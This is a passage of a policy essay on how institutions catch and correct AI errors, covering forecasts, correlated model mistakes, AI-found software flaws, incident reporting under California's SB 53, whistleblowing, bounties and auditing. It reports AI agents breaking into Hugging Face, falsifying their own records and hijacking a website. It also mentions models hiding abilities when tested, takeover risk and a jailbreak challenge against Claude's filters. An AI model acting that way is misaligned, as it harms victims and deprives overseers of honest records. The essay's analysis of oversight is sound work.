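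Surveys of ordinary workplaces support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. Many people use AI, but it is not yet part of most employees' daily work. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in an earlier survey, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily.

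The evidence is different inside AI laboratories. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk, Narayanan (2026) agrees that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself. He says his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. He takes this possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, is more worried, and writes in *Import AI 458* that people might soon be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

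This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Most of the limits on Narayanan's list slow the spread of AI from laboratories to the rest of society. A company that uses AI to design its next model does not have to wait for hospitals to retrain staff or parliaments to change the law, though it still needs chips and time for experiments.

The attack on Hugging Face supports each side on one point. Slow adoption offered no protection against the model that did most of the damage, because that model had no customers. But resilience worked, because Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, though it might not have caught a more capable attacker.

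Forecasters disagree about how much time remains. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, had warned a Toronto audience of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) suggests that institutions may have several decades. Its panel estimated when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions) said 2047.

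These forecasts are about different events. An AI system could seize power without outperforming nine in ten tax accountants, and the reverse is also possible. Christiano was also describing a risk, whereas a median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not. Someone could put a 10% chance on the broad milestone arriving by 2030 and still give 2050 as a median. The panel answered in April and May, before the attack in July and before Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. The early part of the range matters more to a government than the median, because a one-in-ten chance of running out of time by 2030 is enough reason to prepare.

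### Skills, decisions and trust

Even an institution with plenty of time needs people who can spot a mistake and will act on it. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI wears these people down even when it works as intended. They call current AI systems a "death sentence" for universities, courts and the press, and describe three ways the damage occurs.

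The first is a loss of expertise. Staff who hand their work to AI stop practising it, and new employees no longer learn it from experienced ones. People therefore become less skilled even when the AI is right. If they notice that it is wrong, they have to spend time finding and fixing its errors.

AI also hides how decisions are made. If an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have gone up, and she cannot challenge a rule that nobody will show her. Hartzog and Silbey cite a Dutch case in which an automated system falsely accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. Automation can also remove people who might have refused to follow orders. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders by not passing on a warning of American missiles. The warning turned out to be a system error. Hartzog and Silbey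 doubt that a machine with nothing at stake would ever defy its instructions this way.

The third kind of damage is isolation. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of employees whose colleagues had sent them "workslop", meaning AI output that creates more work than it saves. About half saw the sender as less capable, and 42% as less trustworthy. People who have stopped trusting a colleague may ignore that colleague's report of a real fault.

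Hartzog and Silbey overstate some of their case. They write that AI rarely produces truly original ideas, which is hard to maintain after this year's proofs in mathematics. They also describe research on the loss of skills as being at an early stage, so it is weak support for the claim that AI destroys institutions. Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replies that they compare AI with institutions as they ought to be. In a review for Jotwell, where law professors discuss recent scholarship, Paul Horwitz quotes Perlman's question, "compared to…what?" Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI and no help at all. AI can do little to weaken self-correction at a newspaper that corrected under 2% of its flawed stories before chatbots existed.

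Horwitz thinks this reply partly misses the point. In his view, people had already stopped respecting institutional roles and rules, and AI is "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". If so, the damage from AI is very hard to measure separately from the damage that came before it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, make a narrower, testable claim. They worry about AI failures that weaken the people and procedures that would otherwise catch them. One of these is "calibration debt", which builds up when people rely more and more on a system because it is usually right, even though it has become no more reliable in hard cases.

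Replacing people with a more accurate machine can then produce worse results. Suppose human clerks get 5% of cases wrong and a supervisor catches four errors out of five, so 1% of cases end badly. An AI system replaces the clerks and gets only 2% wrong, but the supervisor has grown used to correct answers and now catches one error in five, so 1.6% of cases end badly. Anyone who measured only the machine's error rate would report that errors had fallen by more than half. These numbers are invented, and Kasneci and Kasneci do not estimate how common the problem is. A manager could test for it by slipping known errors into the supervisor's pile and counting how many the supervisor catches.

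### Gradual disempowerment

The institutions discussed in earlier sections mostly corrected themselves when somebody forced them to. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues ask what will happen to that pressure if people are no longer needed. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and a general who wants troops to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey.

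Each step away from this dependence could look sensible. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The state then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it listens more to the companies. Officials use AI to draft laws and police the streets, and voters get their news and advice from AI. Each change makes the next one harder to resist. All of this could happen without anyone planning a takeover or any AI system rebelling. Elections might continue, but citizens who could no longer strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders would have little power to make the government respect their votes.

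Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough precedent, since their rulers often need little from their people and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, or by using AI to watch their governments more closely than any citizen could before.

The argument also requires AI to replace nearly all human work. The institute's panel gave a median date of about 2050 for something close to that, which would leave democracies several elections in which to act. But they may not feel any urgency, because no single event would resemble the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the opposite problem, an error that happens too fast for people to correct.

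### Models that make the same mistakes

An institution that uses AI to check AI needs models whose errors differ. Researchers can measure this by giving many models the same multiple-choice test and looking at the questions they get wrong.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports such a test with 37 language models and more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models failed on 160 of the questions. If their mistakes had been independent, this should have happened on almost none. Even if each model got 60% of answers wrong, the probability that all 37 would miss a given question would be 0.6³⁷, or about 6 in a billion. Some questions are harder than others, which explains part of the overlap but not which wrong answer the models chose. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers to each of these questions, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven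 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

In some of those cases the models were right and the test's answer key was wrong. This is encouraging, because unanimous disagreement with an official answer can expose a human error, but it also means that some measurements of shared mistakes are a little too high.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same basic design. As AI improves, a model will make fewer mistakes, but a second model checking its work will be more likely to share the ones that remain.

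A majority vote is less useful when models make the same mistakes. In an October 2026 test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Under Condorcet's theorem, a vote of 15 good and independent judges would have been right almost every time.

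At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is little evidence of hidden knowledge, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer about 99% of the time. But it does suggest a better use for a group of models than voting, which is to have a human lawyer look at the questions they disagree on. In this test, at least one model dissented on nearly every question that the majority got wrong. The lawyer would still need to know Colombian law, and Hartzog and Silbey expect that kind of expertise to disappear.

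### Software flaws as a test of AI's help

AI can find errors as well as make them, and software security is a good place to see how much that helps. An error in a program is a definite thing that a second person can reproduce, and the people who maintain the program generally want to know about it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count:

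| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, meaning that maintainers released a fix | 629 |

So maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. A fix protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count how many do.

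Critics give a lower figure than 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 includes only flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure stood at 421 when VulnCheck examined it in September, so by that measure maintainers had fixed 208 more flaws in two months, rather than 15.

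VulnCheck also cites more than 1,600 duplicates as evidence that other people find and fix these flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second record of a flaw Anthropic had already found itself. The company discovered that it had been counting many flaws twice and lowered three of its totals in November. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so each has a reason to prefer its own version.

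Repairs are far behind discoveries. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. The share patched has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers released roughly 100 patches a month over that period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the list, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some of the reports are probably false alarms, which would shorten the wait, but someone still has to read them.

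Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to Poireault, he had examined 34 by early November and decided that 19 described no vulnerability. He confirmed six, all of low severity. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but many reports now reach maintainers without such a review. Anthropic says it cannot check findings fast enough, and it has begun sending unchecked ones in bulk to maintainers who ask for everything. Those maintainers must then do the checking themselves, with much less money than Anthropic has.

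Companies that own their software have coped better. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These firms can tell their engineers to drop other work. KIberblick also runs a small AI search for flaws in open-source software, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported. It checks each finding and attaches proof before sending it. These are the company's claims about its own product, but they suggest volunteers will fix flaws if somebody else checks them first.

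This is roughly what the model of the correction loop would predict. If AI noticed every fault in the hospital example and nothing else changed, the loop would complete 24 times in 100 instead of 19. The gain would be larger if AI also wrote and tested the patches. A maintainer would still have to make sure that a patch from a stranger's AI does not introduce a new flaw before accepting it.

The slow repairs have not led to disaster so far. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. But AI products also add flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens in programs that use a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI assistants to other software. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made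 public, but many of the others still had no fix.

### What users notice and what they miss

Johnson, a technical writer, thinks Harari overlooks how quickly software improves through agile development. Developers release a new version about every two weeks and use feedback from users to adjust the next one. Johnson compares this to the amendment procedure in the US Constitution, though agile development is far faster.

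It works well for errors that users can see and dislike, but hardly any of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger are of that kind. A program with a security hole usually behaves normally until somebody attacks it, so its users have nothing to complain about. Users also tend to miss rare errors. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, almost everyone who uses it will report that it works. Users won't complain about losing a skill either, because the loss shows only when the tool fails.

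Johnson also uses AI to correct himself. Before commenting on an important strategy document at work, he asked Google's Gemini whether it agreed with his views. It mostly did, and it helped him soften some of his more pointed remarks. That may well have spared him some embarrassment. But if everyone who reviews the document does the same, its writers may never read the blunt comment that would have made them fix it.

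## Ways to find errors that an institution would rather hide

Someone inside an institution often knows about faults that users cannot see, but may have good reasons to keep quiet. Airline pilots faced this problem long before AI engineers did, and aviation has had half a century to test its solution.

### Reports that pilots send to NASA

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) recounts that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their employer, but it had no way to warn other airlines.

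The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a confidential reporting programme the next year. Pilots were unlikely to confess to the FAA, since it can fine them or suspend their licences, so the agency asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a procedure in which a pilot, controller or mechanic reports what happened on a form with a separate strip for the sender's name. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its staff then delete whatever could identify the people involved. Two experts screen every report within three days. By 2021, NASA had sent out more than 6,800 alerts and notices about hazards.

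The receipt gives pilots a selfish reason to report. If the FAA hears of a violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

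AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, written for private pilots, confirms that many pilots file reports to get this waiver. A pilot who files only to keep a licence still warns others about hazards such as a confusing runway sign.

The FAA writes that nobody's confidentiality has been breached under NASA's management. The number of crashes the system has prevented is harder to establish, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades. Nobody can work out how common a hazard is from the number of voluntary reports about it. The system is also financially vulnerable, because the FAA pays for it and the two agencies have to renew their agreement every five years.

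### A crash investigator outside the regulator

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It started in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975. Investigators need this independence because the regulator may have helped to cause the crash. The NTSB concluded that the TWA pilots descended too early because air traffic control procedures were unclear. The FAA ran air traffic control, so an FAA investigator would have had to blame his own employer.

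The NTSB can demand evidence, and American law bars lawyers from using its reports in suits for damages, which makes cooperating a little safer for manufacturers. The agency still relies on the manufacturer's engineers to explain the aircraft, so it is less independent than its legal powers suggest.

AI has no equivalent of either body. An OpenAI employee who saw the agents' message board in June 2026 could not send a confidential report to a neutral agency that would warn other developers. Anthropic searched its own transcripts only after OpenAI went public in July. METR could investigate because OpenAI invited it to.

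Aviation's error-reporting system would be hard to copy in AI. AI engineers don't have licences, so a regulator can't encourage them to report errors by promising not to suspend one. They are more likely to fear punishment by their employer, which a regulator's promise of leniency wouldn't prevent. Anonymity is also harder to protect. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone in the field could guess which company a report about 1,200 agents on a message board came from.

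### What AI companies must report

California and the European Union have made some reports compulsory. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

| | Reports to NASA | California's SB 53 | EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Anyone, voluntarily | Developers of frontier models | Developers |
| **Who receives the report** | NASA | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office |
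| **Deadline** | Ten days to qualify for the waiver | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| **What the public sees** | A searchable database of anonymous reports | Nothing from individual reports; officials send legislators an anonymous yearly summary | No duty to publish individual reports |

Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

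- Somebody gets hold of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or tampers with them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
- The company loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured.
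- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A state official said at a hearing in August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The official's conclusion is easy to accept for the first three kinds, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The fourth is less clear. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and the agents went further by falsifying parts of their own records. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

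Other cases fall outside the law more clearly. If thieves stole a company's most dangerous model and nobody was injured, the theft alone would not require a report. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, in part by limiting reports of hacking to cases of physical harm. Mission Local adds that the law did not cover the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of the hijacking from Reuters.

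A narrow definition would help the state office, which has few AI specialists and could miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones. But the main purpose of SB 53 is to collect evidence for later laws, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains, and the break-in produced more evidence about runaway agents than any earlier event. The paper concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. OpenAI now agrees, although it had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its support will help, but it will also give the company a say in what the stronger version requires.

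The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to sign, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the EU's rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, and it is doubtful whether they cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-model laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

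Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how well SB 53 is working. Its first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and CalMatters (2025) points out that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

A company that fails to report faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If the state discovered one in five hidden incidents, the expected penalty for hiding one would be at most $200,000, while reporting it might lead to lawsuits and lost customers that cost many times more. At a large AI company, the law therefore mainly influences people who would obey it regardless of the penalty or who fear the embarrassment of breaking it.

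### Protection for employees who speak up

The state is more likely to discover a hidden incident if employees can report it safely. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

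California's AI law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who runs the computers and discovers something alarming may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law. But if the state was right that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, an employee who revealed it might have exposed a danger but no legal violation.

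European law protects a wider range of whistleblowers. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors and former employees as well as staff.

Part of SB 53 addresses the other reason Burris found for employees' silence, the belief that speaking up is futile. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on what the company has done about it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. If such a channel had carried the June alert to OpenAI's leaders, they could not have said in July that they did not know about the message board. A quarterly meeting would still have been too slow to prevent the attack.

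### Judging work before anyone knows the result

Scientists hide errors when they leave disappointing results unpublished, and journals seldom print such results. With a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. Reviewers then read the finished paper, mainly to check that the researchers followed the plan.

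In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A little arithmetic shows how strange the 96% is. If a fraction *t* of the hypotheses is true, and a study detects a real effect with probability *w*, then the share of significant results ought to be:

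*t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

If half the hypotheses are true, and studies detect 80% of real effects and have a 5% false-positive rate, 42.5% of results should be positive, which is close to the figure for registered reports. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% would be. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to test almost nothing but true ideas in very large studies, and replication rates are too low for that to be true.

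Scheel and colleagues did not assign papers to the two groups at random, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to honesty. Many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format for claims they already doubt. But only about half of the registered reports that tested new ideas had positive results, so replications explain a small part of the gap. Registered reports do not fix a badly chosen measure, and they suit exploratory work poorly. Their main weakness is that they are optional, so a researcher who wants to be free to bury a result can submit to another journal. Törnberg would go further for research by AI agents and let journals publish all sound work, using importance only to decide what readers see first.

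AI companies can choose what to show in much the same way. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each of ten tests has a 20% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one test misses the fault is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so a company that picks which test to report after seeing the results will usually have a clean one to present. If it must name the test beforehand, the chance of a clean result falls to 20%.

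SB 53 is a partial solution. A large developer must publish its framework, including the thresholds it uses, and must summarise the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company still chooses the tests and judges the results, but outsiders can check whether it keeps its public commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to do this in September 2026, when it said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could notice the omission because the commitment was public, but outsiders have no similar way to notice that an incident report is missing.

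### Bounties

An institution can also pay outsiders to find its errors. Software companies have long offered bug bounties, which are rewards for privately reporting a security flaw so that the company can fix it. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Some 339 people tried, in more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge and shared $55,000.

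ERROR, a project led from the University of Bern, pays reviewers to search influential scientific papers for mistakes and pays them more for finding serious ones. It also pays the papers' authors to cooperate, because it needs their data and consent. Authors who know about a serious mistake in their work are still the most likely to refuse.

More generally, the sponsor limits what outsiders find by choosing the question. Anthropic learned a lot about its filters because it had asked about filters. No bounty at OpenAI would have rewarded an outsider for discovering that staff had restarted a test too soon, and no outsider could have seen it.

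Bounties also attract worthless reports now that AI can write a plausible one in seconds. Stenberg stopped paying for reports about curl at the end of January 2026 because too few described a real flaw and the rest were exhausting his volunteers. A deposit that the sponsor refunds for honest reports might discourage spam, but it would also discourage a student who had found a real error and couldn't afford the deposit.

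### Markets that bet on replication

A replication market rewards people who suspect an error, even if they can't prove it as a bounty would require. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a new study confirms a published finding and nothing if it does not. When the contract trades at 60 cents, traders collectively put the chance of confirmation at roughly 60%. A junior researcher who distrusts a famous professor's result can bet against it without putting their name to a criticism.

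In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects in which researchers had used prediction markets to bet on whether 103 findings would replicate. Treating a price above 50 cents as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since about half of the findings replicated. The markets are useful for deciding which papers to check first, but a journal that retracted papers on such evidence would retract many sound ones.

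Trading may not be necessary, because a journal could get nearly all the benefit from an anonymous questionnaire. Gordon and colleagues also surveyed the researchers on how likely each finding was to replicate. The average answers had a correlation of 0.56 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 for the market prices.

Prediction markets work worst for findings that attract few traders or are unlikely to be replicated, which is where they would be most valuable. If only a dozen people trade, one confident person with spare money can set the price, and that person may be the researcher who published the finding. Traders also need a replication to settle their bets. Suppose someone believes that a finding has a 70% chance of replicating and can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. The expected profit is 20 cents. If only one finding in twenty is ever tested, and the organisers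 refund the other bets, the expected profit falls to 1 cent, which is hardly enough to justify reading the paper. SCORE asked forecasters about some 3,000 claims, far more than anyone could replicate.

Forecasting sites already take predictions about AI, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but they are much less suited to finding hidden errors. People who bet that a company is concealing a dangerous incident get paid only if the truth comes out.

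### Who pays the evaluator

Each of these methods misses some faults that only a person with inside access can find, so someone has to be paid to go in and look. Aviation is a warning as well as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the FAA let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

AI companies have mostly set the terms of evaluators' access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised permanent access, which should let evaluators see more, but either company can still withdraw it.

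SB 813, California's latest law on the subject, is meant to make evaluators more credible. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. No company has to hire one. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists Connecticut and Virginia as having similar arrangements.

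The rule on fees is sensible, but it doesn't remove the main temptation, which is to please the client in order to be rehired. If the client is free to hire somebody else, an auditor who charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep the client for ten years has $9 million at stake after the first audit, even if no single fee depends on what the audit finds.

There is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and someone checks their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a random half of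 the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the fear of a second team. Smoke is also much easier to measure than whether a model will deceive its users. Still, the experiment is the closest thing to proof that the same kind of auditor becomes more honest under different rules.

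Rosenbacke and colleagues propose similar funding for AI. All the leading companies would pay into a pool, and an independent body would use it to employ the evaluators. They borrow a test from NASA, which has separate teams check software that astronauts' lives depend on. The checkers need their own methods, managers and budget, because a company can influence them through any one of the three. If the evaluators also followed Törnberg's advice to choose AI reviewers from different model families, they would not have to ask a model about its own conduct, as METR did.

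A pool doesn't remove an evaluator's hope of a better job. Few people understand frontier models, and they move between employers. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives California's incident reports. These moves aren't improper, and a regulator needs such people. But an evaluator who expects to apply to a company next year has a reason to be gentle with it now. A waiting period between the two jobs would weaken that reason, but it would also put off some good candidates.

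### Findings that nobody acts on

Each of these methods can expose an error without getting it fixed. In 1969 two trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, and the NTSB called for equipment that would stop a train automatically when its crew made a mistake. The NTSB had the independence, access and expertise that AI evaluators lack, and it published its advice, but it could not make the railways pay for the equipment. Congress required it in 2008, after a driver who had been sending text messages ran a red signal in Los Angeles and 25 people died. The railways finished installing it in December 2020. By the NTSB's count, the equipment could have prevented about 150 accidents that killed more than 300 people in the meantime.

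## Ways to make institutions act on errors in time

American trains fitted with the equipment the NTSB wanted now brake without anyone having to admit a mistake first. Several proposals for AI similarly aim to make it harder for the people in charge to leave a known error uncorrected.

### Triggers

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to decide in the middle of a panic whether the fall was bad enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same principle to AI, where a company would commit in advance to halt a training run or a release when a measurement passes a set threshold.

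The measurement will often be inconclusive, so the rule has to specify who has the burden of proof. Suppose companies want to train 100 models, of which 10 would be dangerous. Tests flag 5 of the dangerous models, are inconclusive on 4 and wrongly clear 1. Of the 90 safe models, they wrongly flag 9, are inconclusive on 18 and clear 63.

- If the rule halts a model only when tests show danger, 5 dangerous models go ahead and 9 safe ones have to wait.
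- If the rule halts a model unless tests show that it is safe, 1 dangerous model goes ahead and 27 safe ones have to wait.

The stricter rule stops 4 more dangerous models but delays 18 more safe ones. Those delays are justified if the harm would be permanent, because a company can still train a safe model later, but not if the danger is a chatbot that gives bad recipes. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts is of the stricter kind.

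The amount of computing used in training is the easiest thing to measure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Companies can still train models above either threshold, but they take on extra duties. A company can keep a training run just under such a threshold, and the threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a model just under the threshold can do what once took eight times as much computing. A threshold based on dangerous abilities doesn't become outdated in this way, but the company usually runs the tests, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

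Triggers can also change behaviour before they take effect. China introduced an automatic halt for share trading in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it closed the market early on two of four trading days. Critics thought that investors had rushed to sell before the halt, which made the falls worse. An AI company might likewise rush to finish a training run before a rule applies.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it took to build a model and how long outsiders took to review it. The company would also list in advance what the reviewers must finish before its next big step, and would have to pause only if something on that list was unfinished. A widening gap between the two times would serve only as a warning, because the length of a review is not a reliable measure of its quality. They expect companies to manipulate the figures, for instance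 by starting the building clock late. They also concede that a trigger for pausing still depends on the judgement of whoever defines and measures it.

### A person who can refuse

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, the company's managers withdrew it, and seven astronauts died the next day. The engineers had noticed and reported the fault, but they had no power to stop the launch.

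Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each leading AI company who could block any action on a short, published list. The list might include starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, and letting agents work outside an isolated environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Every major decision would also have a named owner and a record of any objections, written before the decision was made. If the owner overrode a warning, the public would learn the owner's name but not the objector's.

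Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in this idea, but they openly describe how it can fail. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A company could also draw up a list so narrow that nothing on it ever happens, or withdraw from the contract that gives the supervisor power. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as unproven. A simple test would be for the supervisor to order a halt on an ordinary day while an observer times how long the agents keep running.

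Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious. Some surgeons keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients, and a supervisor who is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful models would have a similar reason to reject models. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge whether a decision was reasonable given what the person responsible knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. That reduces the problem, though reviewers who know about a disaster will find it hard to ignore.

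### Approval before release and liability after harm

In a 2023 article for *The Economist*, which Econlib quotes, Harari called for "an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for new technology". Under such a system, a company must prove its case to officials before selling anything, whereas under liability it can sell what it likes but people it harms can sue.

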